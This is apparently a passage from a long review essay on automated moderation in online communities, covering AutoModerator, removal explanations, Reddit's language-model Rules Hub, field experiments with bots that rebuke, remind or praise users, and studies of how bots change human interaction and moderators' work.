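In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied AutoModerator, a rule-based program, by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 other moderators. The study shows in detail how moderators used the program in the late 2010s, but 16 interviews can't show how common each problem was. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), the study found that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but also changed the nature of the work and could create unnecessary new tasks.

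Moderators had trouble finding AutoModerator's mistakes. They discover a false positive when they come across it in the queue or when its author complains, and they may never discover a violation that the rule missed. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues concluded that moderators needed audit tools to help them see how well their rules were working and adjust them.

The rules are also hard for anyone else to inspect. Moderators have a reason to keep the patterns private, since a published word list would show spammers what to avoid. But this also hides the patterns from honest members and sometimes from other moderators. According to a comment on the summary by Venkatagiri (2020), in *The Case of Reddit Automoderator*, one person often did most of the configuration. The rules may keep running for years after that person leaves. Some communities are more open without publishing the patterns. For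 example, r/NewToReddit, a subreddit for beginners, tells its members that its AutoModerator comments a lot but will never ban anyone.

Moderators also have to deal with the results. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) observes that they often have to review what AutoModerator has removed and answer complaints about it. Sometimes they duplicate each other's work. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey, 74.5% had at some point found that they and a colleague were handling the same item at once. Most said this was rare, but in large subreddits with a permanent backlog it wasted time they couldn't spare.

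### What members learn from a removal

The beginner who felt like an idiot may conclude that the forum has banned the word, or that it dislikes newcomers. They may also learn nothing, because AutoModerator can remove a comment without telling its author. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. These figures cover all kinds of removals, but automatic ones may remain the hardest to understand. In 2026 Reddit tested automatic notices for people whose posts had been removed without a stated reason, but according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, the test covered only posts that a moderator had removed by hand.

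When bots explain a removal, the explanation is usually about the person's account or the post's formatting rather than how the person behaved. For *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) collected 11.8 million removal messages that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. Accounts with "bot" or "auto" in their names, which would include AutoModerator, posted 10.2 million of them. Of these, 5.6 million were about accounts that were too new, unverified or short of karma, 1.8 million were about formatting, and only about 52,000 were about harmful or illegal content. So a newcomer who hears from a bot is most likely to learn that the community doesn't yet trust their account.

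Social Media Today reports that Reddit has called these limits "invisible barriers". Moderators still have good reason to use them, since the karma requirements that block newcomers also stop spam, as Scott notes in *Reddit mods*.

Corrections may also affect other members, and the effect depends on whether they can see the correction. If the bicycle forum's rule quietly removes insults, readers see a thread without insults, which may change the descriptive norm, much as a swept floor did in Cialdini's parking garage. Quiet removal should do little for the injunctive norm, because nobody sees any disapproval. A public explanation shows disapproval, but it also reveals that someone broke the rule.

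*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) examined such public explanations in r/askreddit and r/science, using 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months. People who had seen an explanation addressed to someone else later posted and interacted more than similar people who hadn't. This is evidence that public explanations don't drive onlookers away, but it doesn't show whether onlookers follow the rules more closely.

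### Whether removals change later conduct

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined how removal explanations related to users' later behavior in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who had received explanations had lower odds of further removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over explanations from bots, which is encouraging for communities that can't spare a person to write each one. This doesn't prove that the two work equally well, because the study could have missed a difference that was too small or too variable to detect.

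Explanations can also deter people from posting again, according to *The Benefits of Explainable Content Moderation*, a blog summary of the same research. But in the survey by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, people who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again. People's intentions a few hours after a removal may differ from what they do in the following months.

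The University of Florida describes a smaller study, by Qiu and a co-author, of about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users committed fewer violations and their posts earned more upvotes, especially if they had received an explanation. None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators probably explain more often when a post looks like an honest mistake, and people who make honest mistakes would probably have improved anyway.

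Zhou, Young and colleagues found better results when messages came from bots rather than people. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each user was to have "complied", meaning that the user neither cut back sharply on posting nor kept having posts removed. Users messaged by bots scored 0.045 higher than those messaged from moderators' personal accounts and 0.078 higher than those messaged from the shared accounts that some teams use. The researchers suggest that people take a bot's message less personally. That is plausible for newcomers, but HagermanBot's critics on Wikipedia, many of them established editors, did take its corrections personally.

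This measure is a problem because someone whose account was too new can "comply" just by waiting, without learning anything about the community. The bots' advantage appeared for every type of violation, so account rules can't explain all of it. But within each type, human moderators presumably handle the cases too difficult for a pattern to catch, and those may involve more stubborn users.

The best evidence that automated removal itself changes behaviour comes from Facebook, where a narrow machine-learning model enforced a platform-wide ban on violence and incitement. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million public comments by adults in the United States from June to August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

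Facebook's model scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless readers chose to view all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. Comments just below and just above the higher threshold are much alike, so any difference in what happens next should be mostly due to the deletion. Economists call this kind of comparison regression discontinuity.

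The threshold didn't fully determine whether Facebook deleted a comment, because user reports and other systems could also affect the outcome. The researchers therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.05 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 fewer violations.

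The table compares their estimates with the averages for comments just below the threshold. "Short threads" had 20 or fewer comments before the one in question, and "violations" are comments that Facebook later hid or deleted.

| Outcome | Average just below threshold | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Later violations in short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 |
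| First-time offenders' posts and comments over 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
| First-time offenders' violations over 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |

Short threads lost over 60% of their later violations and nearly half of their later comments, so part of the fall in violations came from people talking less. The researchers detected no effect in longer threads. After 28 days, first-time offenders were still committing 0.19 fewer violations on average. The estimated effect on how much they posted had shrunk by then, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the effect had disappeared. Merely hiding a comment had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.

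Violations in short threads fell by almost as much (0.88) when the researchers left out further comments by the person whose comment Facebook had deleted. The other participants can't have learned from the punishment, because Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything. They probably had less to retaliate against, or no bad example to copy. The offender did receive a warning, so the study can't separate the deletion's effect on that person from the warning's.

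The estimates apply only to comments near the threshold. They also count only the violations that Facebook caught, so a user who had switched to evasive spelling would appear to have stopped breaking the rules. A threat of violence is an extreme case that many people would recognise as wrong without being told by the site. It is much less certain whether removals teach people a local expectation, such as patience with beginners.

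### How copied rules carry norms between communities

Few moderators enjoy writing text patterns, so they copy them. Someone starting a subreddit can paste in a working rule from another community or a public collection. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues recommended a repository for sharing such tools, which would save a lot of duplicated effort. It would also make it easier to import another community's judgments about what to forbid, along with its thresholds and exceptions.

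How much this matters depends on the norm. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits over ten months. Some norms held across most of Reddit, some were shared by groups of subreddits, and some belonged to a single one. A copied list of racial slurs will therefore suit most subreddits, but a ban on jokes copied from a subreddit that gives scientific answers would be out of place in the bicycle forum. Kim and colleagues also found that subreddits varied considerably in how they enforced even apparently shared standards.

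Copying rules is riskier because communities differ in how often comments break them. The most thorough rule sets are likely to come from the communities with the worst trouble. In the invented example above, one comment in ten broke the rule, and 75% of the filter's flags were correct. If a quiet community where only one comment in two hundred breaks the rule copies that filter, 12% of the flags will be correct, and members will face strict moderation that they did nothing to provoke.

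On Discord, ready-made bots can spread norms even without copying. These bots often offer few settings, so an outside developer's default can reach every server that installs the bot. Suppose a bot's spam filter deletes messages written mostly in capitals, and the owner of an amateur radio server turns it on. Radio operators normally write their call signs in capitals, so the filter starts deleting short messages that contain them. Members switch to lower case, and newcomers soon do the same because everyone else does. The server now has a convention that none of its members wanted and that its owner may not know about.

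Such cases would be easy to miss, since nobody has to announce a rule change. But the evidence that copied rules and default settings change norms is indirect. The studies show that communities differ and rely on shared tools. To show that the tools make communities more alike, researchers would have to follow them before and after they adopt the same rule, and ask members what they expect of one another.

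### Language models as moderators

A language model can check something closer to the norm itself. In August 2026 Reddit announced Rules Hub, which uses large language models to judge whether a post violates the "intent" of a rule moderators wrote in ordinary language. The bicycle forum's moderators could write "Don't belittle people for asking basic questions". A good model should then be able to allow the post from the beginner who felt like an idiot and catch the one from the regular who wrote "Well done, genius".

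Horne's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that moderators choose whether Rules Hub sends a suspected violation to the queue, filters it or removes it. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and read logs of why the system acted. Jhaver, Birman and colleagues wanted audit tools of this kind in 2019. After trials in over 700 communities, Reddit offered the system to new subreddits and planned a wider release later in 2026. Rules Hub and other new tools, including one that advises people while they write, will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that AutoModerator's other functions will stay, and that Reddit has promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators have helped test the replacements.

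Reddit said in August that Rules Hub was not ready to replace existing tools in larger or more complicated communities. Scott reports a moderator's complaint that it could enforce only two of their eight rules. Even with a more accurate filter, many flagged comments would be acceptable, because violations are rare. If a language model caught the same 80% of violations but wrongly flagged only 1% of acceptable comments, it would flag 258 comments in the earlier example, of which 160, or 62%, would be real violations. That is much better than 35%, but still a poor basis for removing comments without review.

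Rules Hub also shifts the interpretation of norms from moderators to a language model. An AutoModerator rule is crude, but a moderator chose its exact terms, and anyone who can read it can predict what it will catch. When a language model applies the rule about belittling people, it determines what counts as belittling in each case. Moderators may find a reason in the logs afterwards, but members can't use the logs to learn in advance where the line is. If models from one company interpret the rules of thousands of subreddits, communities that used to interpret "be civil" in their own ways may drift towards a single interpretation. This is a guess, and the effect would depend on how often moderators overrule the model.

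Reddit is also trying to pass on local judgment through people. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a training queue, introduced in March 2026, where new moderators practise on real examples from their own subreddit and experienced ones can explain the difficult calls. The same tools use AI to suggest removal reasons, so a language model may end up writing the explanation a newcomer learns the community's expectations from.

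## What happens when bots remind, rebuke or praise members

A bot can also try to influence members without removing anything, by reminding them of the rules, rebuking those who break them or praising good contributions. Four field studies have tested such messages. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes an experiment in which Reddit's r/science announced its rules above some discussions. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) rebuked men who had used a racial slur on Twitter. In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) had a bot reply to personal attacks on Reddit. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users. All four studies used fixed messages or sentences assembled from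 ready-made parts, not text from a language model.

| Study | Who received the message | What it said | Apparent speaker | What changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matias, 2016 | Readers of 2,190 science discussions, some with the notice and some without | The rules, and a warning that moderators remove comments that break them | The community's moderators | Newcomers commented 70% more, and 8 percentage points more of their comments followed the rules | Not measured beyond the discussion itself |
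| Munger, 2015 | 191 white men who had aimed a racial slur at someone | Such language hurts real people | A white or black man with few or many followers | Slur use fell after a rebuke from a white man with many followers | Faded over a month; no detectable effect after two |
| Bilewicz and colleagues, published 2021 | 454 Reddit users who had attacked someone | Mild disapproval, a reminder about respect, or an appeal to empathy | A male Reddit user | Attacks fell by 0.5 to 0.7 per hundred comments | Average over 60 days |
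| Oda and colleagues, 2025–26 | Fairly inexperienced users of 12 subreddits | Praise, or news of a lottery win, with an award | A person or an openly automated bot | No rise in activity, and a drop after lottery awards from the bot | First 12 hours |

### Announcing the rules to newcomers

In 2016 r/science had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators, who had removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments in the month before the experiment. Matias and the moderators worried that posting the rules might put people off, or even provoke the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

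For 29 days in August and September, the moderators pinned a notice to the top of randomly chosen discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice welcomed readers, warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and ended, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators hid the notices from themselves so that knowing which discussions had one could not affect what they removed. A program called CivilServant recorded newcomers' comments and whether the moderators removed them.

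Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The notice raised this by about 8 percentage points. It also attracted more newcomers, and Matias acknowledges that moderators may have had to remove more comments as a result. For example, a discussion that would have drawn 100 comments from newcomers without the notice, about 53 of them acceptable and 47 not, would draw about 170 with it. Of these, 61%, or 104, would be acceptable, leaving 66 for the moderators to remove.

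This is good evidence that the notice improved the mix of newcomers' comments, though it comes from a single community. It is weaker evidence that anyone learned a norm. The program could only observe people who commented, so the notice may have discouraged jokers from commenting and reassured serious readers without changing how any individual wrote.

### Rebuking people who insult others

Munger calls his Twitter accounts "bots", but he controlled them by hand, as Woolley notes in *Bots aren't just service tools*. The experiment therefore tested the effect of messages a bot might send, not the effect of automation itself.

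Munger searched for tweets that directed a racial slur against black people at another user. He kept only senders who were white men, were regularly offensive and did not seem to be joking with a friend. He left some of these men alone and sent the others a reply reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language. The accounts that sent the replies all had cartoon portraits with the same face and clothes, but their skin colour and names suggested either a white or a black man. Each account had either at most 10 followers or 500 to 550, which Munger had bought. Only three of the men accused an account of being a bot.

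The reply clearly reduced slurs only when it came from a white man with many followers. In the first week, the 50 men who received this reply used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after allowing for their earlier behaviour. The difference averaged 0.16 over two weeks and 0.11 over a month. The estimated reductions for the other three accounts were smaller and could have been due to chance. With about 50 men in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out an effect from those accounts.

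The rebuke may also have backfired for some men. Among the 84 whose profiles showed a real name or photograph, those rebuked by the black account with few followers used the slur more often afterwards. But these men were split among five groups, so each group was very small and the result needs a larger trial. Munger later ran a similar experiment on political abuse, according to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*. Accounts posing as fellow Democrats or Republicans rebuked people who had been hostile to Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, and moral appeals reduced incivility.

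Bilewicz and colleagues did use a bot, and they disguised it as a human user. They bought a Reddit account with a posting history and over 500 karma, delayed each reply by three to six minutes, and had a person post from the account about octopuses and jazz albums. When the bot detected a personal attack in r/MensRights or r/TooAfraidToAsk, it replied with one of three kinds of message. A typical disapproving message expressed sympathy, then added, "let's try to express our points without hurtful language". The table gives the share of people's comments that were personal attacks.

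| Message | People | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General value of respect | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy with the victim | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The falls are statistically significant, but the comparison is shaky because the researchers didn't assign the messages at random. The people who received none came from other subreddits. The researchers also measured the people who got a bot reply from just after an attack, when they might soon have calmed down anyway, whereas the control group's 60 days started at a random time. And the study included only people who commented at least as much afterwards as before, so it leaves out anyone the bot drove away. Four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, which made the detection software.

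A larger experiment, which did use random assignment, found much less of an effect. From November 2019 to April 2020, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, used disguised bots to reply to Reddit users who had just insulted someone. The researchers wrote 35 replies for the bots to choose from, ranging from apologies and appreciation to memes and "stop fighting in here". The treatment group contained 2,955 people.

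The paper's abstract calls such replies effective, but its results are mostly null. People who received one were as likely as the control group to insult someone in the following week. They averaged 1.17 to 1.28 insults, depending on the kind of reply, compared with 1.14 in the control group.

The encouraging result comes from a statistical model of how many insults people posted. A reply multiplied the expected number by 1.064, and then by 0.987 for every percentage point of the person's earlier comments that had been insults. So for someone whose comments had been *x* per cent insults, the overall effect was

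1.064 × 0.987^*x*.

This equals 1 when *x* is about 4.7. Under the model, replies would have slightly increased insults from people below that level and reduced them from people above it. For someone at 20%, the reduction would be about 18%. But insults did not fall as a share of these people's comments, so the researchers suggest that some may have become less active without becoming more polite.

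The two teams worked in different communities. After a pilot, Hemphill and colleagues avoided men's rights forums because they thought the bots would be unwelcome there, whereas Bilewicz and colleagues chose r/MensRights as one of their two communities. Hemphill's team also followed people for only a week. Their study is still the better test because it used random assignment, and it suggests that a polite reply from a stranger has little effect on most people who insult others.

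### Giving awards for good contributions

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Oda and colleagues tested praise in 12 large subreddits about general advice and knowledge. They looked for recent, uncontroversial posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users, and gave some of them a one-dollar Reddit award. Everyone could see the award, but only the recipient could see who had sent it and why.

The awards came either from an apparent person, who wrote "Hi, Reddit stranger", or from an account that announced "I'm a bot, beep boop". Both kinds of account were automated, so the experiment tested the effect of what recipients believed about the sender. Each sender gave one of four reasons for the award: the recipient's logic, their emotional tone and empathy, their moral integrity, or a win in "today's lottery". These eight combinations and a control group that received nothing made nine conditions,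 with 263 to 275 observations in each and 2,442 in all.

Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the apparent human, usually to say thank you. Among those who heard from the "human", people praised for their logic or morals replied more often than lottery winners. So at least some recipients read the messages and cared who had sent them.

But none of the awards led people to post more over the next 12 hours. People who won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009). Perhaps they found it a little discouraging to get a prize from a machine for nothing in particular.

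It may also be a fluke. The researchers had planned to correct their p-values for the number of tests, but reported them uncorrected after seeing the surprising results. Without correction, each of the eight comparisons with a control group could look "significant" by chance. Correcting for only those eight, on a single outcome, would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.006. The lottery award's p-value of 0.009 would fail, and the experiment had many more than eight tests. The experiment's one hopeful result, that contributions received more votes after a "human" had praised their author's morals, has the same problem. The researchers say it disappears under stricter tests.

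The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because activity on Reddit varies so much. An earlier Reddit experiment, with a larger sample in each condition, found that awards increased effort, and the award on German Wikipedia helped to retain newcomers. The awards in the earlier Reddit experiment were anonymous. Reddit has also since replaced its award system with a more commercial one, so awards may mean less there than they used to.

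### Replies written by language models

Unlike a bot that posts a fixed message, a language model can respond to what a person said. This should be an advantage in counterspeech, the practice of answering hateful or abusive posts instead of removing them. When people rate replies, those that take account of the context can seem more persuasive than generic ones, according to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026). Field trials have been less encouraging.

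Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages on X (formerly Twitter). Accounts that looked like ordinary users replied to most of them with either a fixed message or one that the language model Llama 3 wrote for that reply, assigned at random. The replies either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, such as a damaged reputation.

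| Reply | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Share who deleted the original post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.07 | 7.1% |
| Fixed warning | 8.04 | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 warning | 9.16 | 5.2% |
| Fixed appeal to empathy | 9.20 | 3.9% |
| Llama 3 appeal to empathy | 8.18 | 3.7% |

Only the fixed warning significantly reduced hateful posts. People who received Llama 3's warning wrote about 0.84 more hateful posts than people who received the fixed one (p = 0.032), after adjusting for differences between the groups. The "backfire" in the title therefore mostly means that Llama 3's messages did worse than the fixed ones. The clearest harm compared with sending no message was that people who received Llama 3's appeal to empathy were about 3 percentage points less likely to delete their post, and the fixed appeal did almost as badly. Because the study made 12 comparisons with the control group, these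 results need the same caution as those for the lottery awards.

The researchers suspect that recipients recognised the text as machine-written and resented it, but did not ask them. Counterspeech can still work in other cases. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* reports that such replies reduced hate speech and its spread on social media.

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested private conversations with chatbots that were not disguised as people. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they worked with the moderators of seven subreddits to invite people whose toxic comments had been removed to chat. About 12% agreed, giving 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group with no conversation. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models.

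At first the chatbots asked people about the comment the subreddit had removed. One version told stories and another cited the community's norms, and participants often found both condescending. One participant asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" In a second round, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them ask about online behaviour in general. The share of conversations that included some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share that were hostile fell from 29% to 11%. Some people thanked the chatbot, confided in it or promised to do better.

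Over the following month, they were not measurably less toxic on average than the control group, nor measurably less likely to have another comment removed. This result deserves more weight than the promises, which people may have made out of politeness or found hard to keep. It also casts doubt on using ratings to judge which messages work, since a conversation can go well without changing behaviour much.

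Newer models might do better. Oda and colleagues considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to accompany each award, but dropped the idea because its comments were generic and repetitive, a weakness that is probably temporary. Several participants told Foote and colleagues' chatbots that they knew their comments were toxic and didn't mind, and better writing would help less with people like them.

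### Why some messages worked better than others

Many newcomers probably learned something from the notice in r/science. Much of Reddit welcomes jokes, so a first-time visitor could easily break the rule against them by accident. People seldom learn anything new from a rebuke, since a man who aims a racial slur at a stranger already knows that it is offensive. Information about norms also achieved little in an experiment that showed 4,081 people a simulated news feed (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024, *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*). None of the seven kinds of message tested, including ones about what other people do and what they approve of, reduced engagement with harmful posts.

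However, information can't be the whole explanation, because Munger's accounts all sent the same sentence and only one kind clearly had an effect. The r/science notice also threatened removal and mentioned 1,200 moderators, so newcomers may have responded to the prospect of enforcement as much as to the rules. None of the four main studies included questions about what people thought others did or approved of, so they can't show whether any message changed a descriptive or an injunctive norm.

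The speaker's standing is a plausible second reason. Munger's most effective account belonged to the recipients' own group and seemed to have a following, and the r/science notice was posted on behalf of people with power over the discussion. Studies of imitation in Twitch chat also suggest that status matters. The direct evidence is still thin, since it comes largely from 50 men and relies on purchased followers to signal status.

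Munger's accounts all seemed human, so they can't show whether seeming human matters. In Oda and colleagues' experiment, accounts that seemed human got more replies. But when the "human" and the bot sent the same message, there was no significant difference in how much recipients went on to post. Similarly, in the laboratory game, labelling a player as an AI changed neither contributions nor beliefs about norms. On Reddit, removal messages from bots were associated with better compliance than messages from people. Members may accept a bot that applies a rule more readily than one that offers moral guidance. That would fit the complaints about condescending chatbots, though none of these studies compared the two kinds of bot directly.

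The r/science notice and the rebukes differed in timing as well as audience, so comparing them can't show that newcomers learn from reminders while habitual offenders ignore them. The notice reached people before they had written anything, so nobody had to back down in public. Evidence on how habitual offenders respond is inconsistent. In Foote and colleagues' study, people with a more toxic history were much more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. In Hemphill and colleagues' study, frequent insulters were the only people who posted fewer insults after a reply. Munger's subjects were all regularly offensive, and some still changed their behavior for a few weeks.

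Who offenders associate with may matter more than how often they offend. Lee (2024), in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, describes research on subreddits devoted to hate, where counterspeech changed people's behaviour only when it was hostile. Members of such a subreddit can see that other regulars approve of what they write, and one polite stranger's objection is weak evidence against that. The bicycle forum is in a better position. A pinned note asking people to say what they have tried would probably help beginners who don't know the custom. The regular who wrote "Well done, genius" already knows that the forum expects patience, and is more likely to care if other regulars object than if a bot does.

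## Who upholds the norms once bots do part of the work

Regulars' disapproval can influence people only if regulars still express it. If the bicycle forum's regulars leave a bot to ask "what have you tried?", they lose what they used to get from asking the question themselves, even if everyone thinks the bot does the job well.

Ana, a regular on the forum, used to ask newcomers the question herself. She was patient and usually right, so other members came to respect her judgment. Occasionally a newcomer objected that a photograph of a snapped cable made the question pointless. Others joined in, and members eventually agreed that a good photograph was enough. A bot that posts a fixed question can't discuss an objection like that. On Wikipedia, newcomers who tried to discuss a revert with a bot got no reply.

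People like Ana often have no official role. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* points out that formal moderators do only part of the work of fostering a community, and that these moderators also found and promote communities, write content and make policy. Handing enforcement to a program could therefore affect much more than enforcement. Two large studies of Reddit have looked for such side effects, both using data from the years when bots were rule-based.

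### Who replies to whom

*The Effect of Bots on Human Interaction in Online Communities* (Safadi, Lalor and Berente, 2021) is an early conference version of the first study. The full version, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2024, covers almost 70 million posts from subreddits where bots became more active between 2005 and 2019. It distinguishes two kinds of bot. Reflexive bots follow fixed rules to post content or reply to other people's. For example, WikiTextBot answered any post containing a Wikipedia link with a summary of the linked page. Supervisory bots moderate, and can delete posts or ban users.

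The researchers treated replies between humans as a network and looked for three patterns in it. Imagine that the bicycle forum has only five members: Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Elif.

- **Direct reciprocity** means that two people respond to each other. Ana tells Ben how to adjust his gears, and Ben answers Ana's question about tyres.
- **Generalized reciprocity** means that people who have received something pass it on to somebody else. Ana helps Ben, Ben helps Cara, and Cara helps Dev. Nobody has repaid the person who helped them.
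- **Preferential attachment** means that people with many connections attract more. Say Ana has talked with Ben, Cara and Dev, who have never talked with one another. Elif then joins and writes to one of the four. If she chose at random, Ana's chance would be 1 in 4. If each person's chance were proportional to their connections, Ana's would be 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 1 in 2.

Where reflexive bots were more active, the study found less direct reciprocity and more generalized reciprocity. Where supervisory bots were more active, it found less preferential attachment, so already popular users stood out less. Lalor (2025), in *Helper bots in online communities diminish human interaction*, summarises these results for general readers but gives only their direction, not their size. Size matters because with 70 million posts even a trivial change could be statistically significant.

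The result for reflexive bots means that people can have more contacts but fewer conversations. A forum with five members has ten possible pairs. Ten comments could make up five exchanges in which each person answers the other, or they could link all ten pairs with one unanswered comment each. The second case has twice as many connections but no conversations. Lalor suggests that reflexive bots have this effect because they often reply or interrupt where two people would otherwise have talked. This is a reasonable guess, since a reader who gets WikiTextBot's summary of an article has less reason to ask the poster what it says.

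The conference version reported that reflexive bots increased the "depth" of discourse. The two findings may be compatible, even though they seem opposed, because a thread can be ten replies deep with a different person writing each reply.

### Popular members and norm-setters

The result for supervisory bots bears more directly on norms, but only as Lalor interprets it. Lalor argues that, without such bots, the best-connected members would establish and enforce a community's norms, and that automated moderation makes these members less necessary. The universities' press releases go further. Roddel (2025), in *Bots increase online user engagement but stifle meaningful discussion, study shows*, describes a smaller role for human moderators, and Terry College of Business' *More chatter and less connection* says that bots replace moderators in guiding discussion.

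The researchers measured who replied to whom, which doesn't show whether a well-connected member was upholding norms, telling jokes or picking fights. Suppose the bicycle forum's most popular member posts memes that draw hundreds of replies, and a new bot deletes memes. The reply network would become less concentrated even though nobody had stopped enforcing norms.

New rules can also change a network without a bot. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) followed large subreddits for a year and a half as their rules changed. Users became more clustered when subreddits added rules about the structure of posts and, surprisingly, interacted more after subreddits restricted what people could post. When moderators write a rule and install a bot to enforce it, researchers studying the bot could easily credit it with the effect of the rule.

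Testing Lalor's interpretation would require reading the comments and counting who corrects whom before and after the bot arrives. The second study did roughly this, but only for moderators.

### Whether moderators police less and nurture more

When a bot takes over part of their work, moderators might feel superfluous and gradually leave, or they might use the time they save to help people or to police more strictly. *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, by He, Hong and Raghu, examines which of these happened in 156 subreddits that began using AutoModerator in 2013 or 2014, before Reddit built it into the site. Qinglai He's dissertation, *Online Platform Policy and User Engagement* (2021), contains an earlier version of the study, with an explanation of the method and fuller results.

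Two graduate students labelled 1,017 comments by moderators as policing, explanation, suggestion or casual talk, and the researchers used these to train a language model to sort the rest. Policing meant enforcing a rule, for instance by telling someone that their post was a repost. Casual talk included remarks such as a friendly comment about a photograph. The researchers then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare, month by month, subreddits that had adopted the bot with subreddits that had not yet done so.

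After subreddits adopted the bot, their moderators posted 20.2% more policing comments (20.9% in the published version), or about 13 more a month for a subreddit with the average of 64. Explanations rose by 14.9%, although that estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The increase in policing is not what one would expect if the bot had simply taken over this work.

According to the published version, the extra policing mostly concerned subjective rules. This makes sense because AutoModerator can check whether a title is in the right format but not whether a post is good. In an interview with Becker (2022) in *Man or Machine?*, Qinglai He gives an example from r/dataisbeautiful, a chart subreddit that He helped moderate. Its first rule required high-quality visualisations, and the moderators mostly judged quality themselves.

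The rise in explanations is weaker evidence of nurturing than it seems. A single comment could count as policing, explanation and suggestion at once, and the dissertation's averages imply that a typical moderation comment carried about two of these labels. Much of the "nurturing" therefore consisted of telling people why their posts had been removed. The published version attributes the extra activity mainly to the explaining that subjective policing requires. In the 95 subreddits that the dissertation followed for six months before and after adoption, explanations and suggestions rose mostly in the first few months, and only the increase in policing lasted.

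The averages also hide a sharp difference between larger and smaller subreddits.

| Moderators' comments | Change in smaller subreddits | Change in larger subreddits |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | −7% | +47% |
| Explanations | −12% | +42% |
| Suggestions | −15% | +29% |
| Casual talk | −16% | +5% |

These figures are regression coefficients read as percentages, as in the dissertation, which somewhat understates the large increases. None of the falls in smaller subreddits is individually significant at the 5% level. But when the analysis also accounted for how many written rules a subreddit had, the falls in small subreddits with few rules were clearer and larger. Their moderators posted roughly 22% fewer policing comments, 29% fewer explanations, 29% fewer suggestions and 19% less casual talk. In a small community with simple rules, the bot can do most of the work, and the human moderators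 seem to have done less of everything. The bicycle forum is probably such a community.

It is less clear whether moderators in general became less sociable. He, Hong and Santanam (2020) concluded in *Machine-assisted Regulation, Online Participation and Human Moderation*, an early version based on 161 subreddits, that delegation weakened moderators' role as ordinary members. The dissertation likewise reports that casual talk fell 16% in subreddits of every size, but its own estimates show a slight rise in larger subreddits and no significant change across all subreddits.

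The whole study has some limitations. The researchers dated adoption from AutoModerator's first public comment, but the program can remove posts silently, so some subreddits may have started using it earlier. By the end of 2014 every subreddit in the sample had the bot, which leaves the later months without a proper comparison group. Moderators might also have installed the bot because they had already decided to police more. But the adopters showed no unusual trend beforehand, and 15 moderators told the researchers they had no particular agenda. One said nothing had changed except that they had more time to review posts. The count also leaves out unseen work, including the hours moderators spend maintaining AutoModerator's filters.

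### Fitting the two studies together

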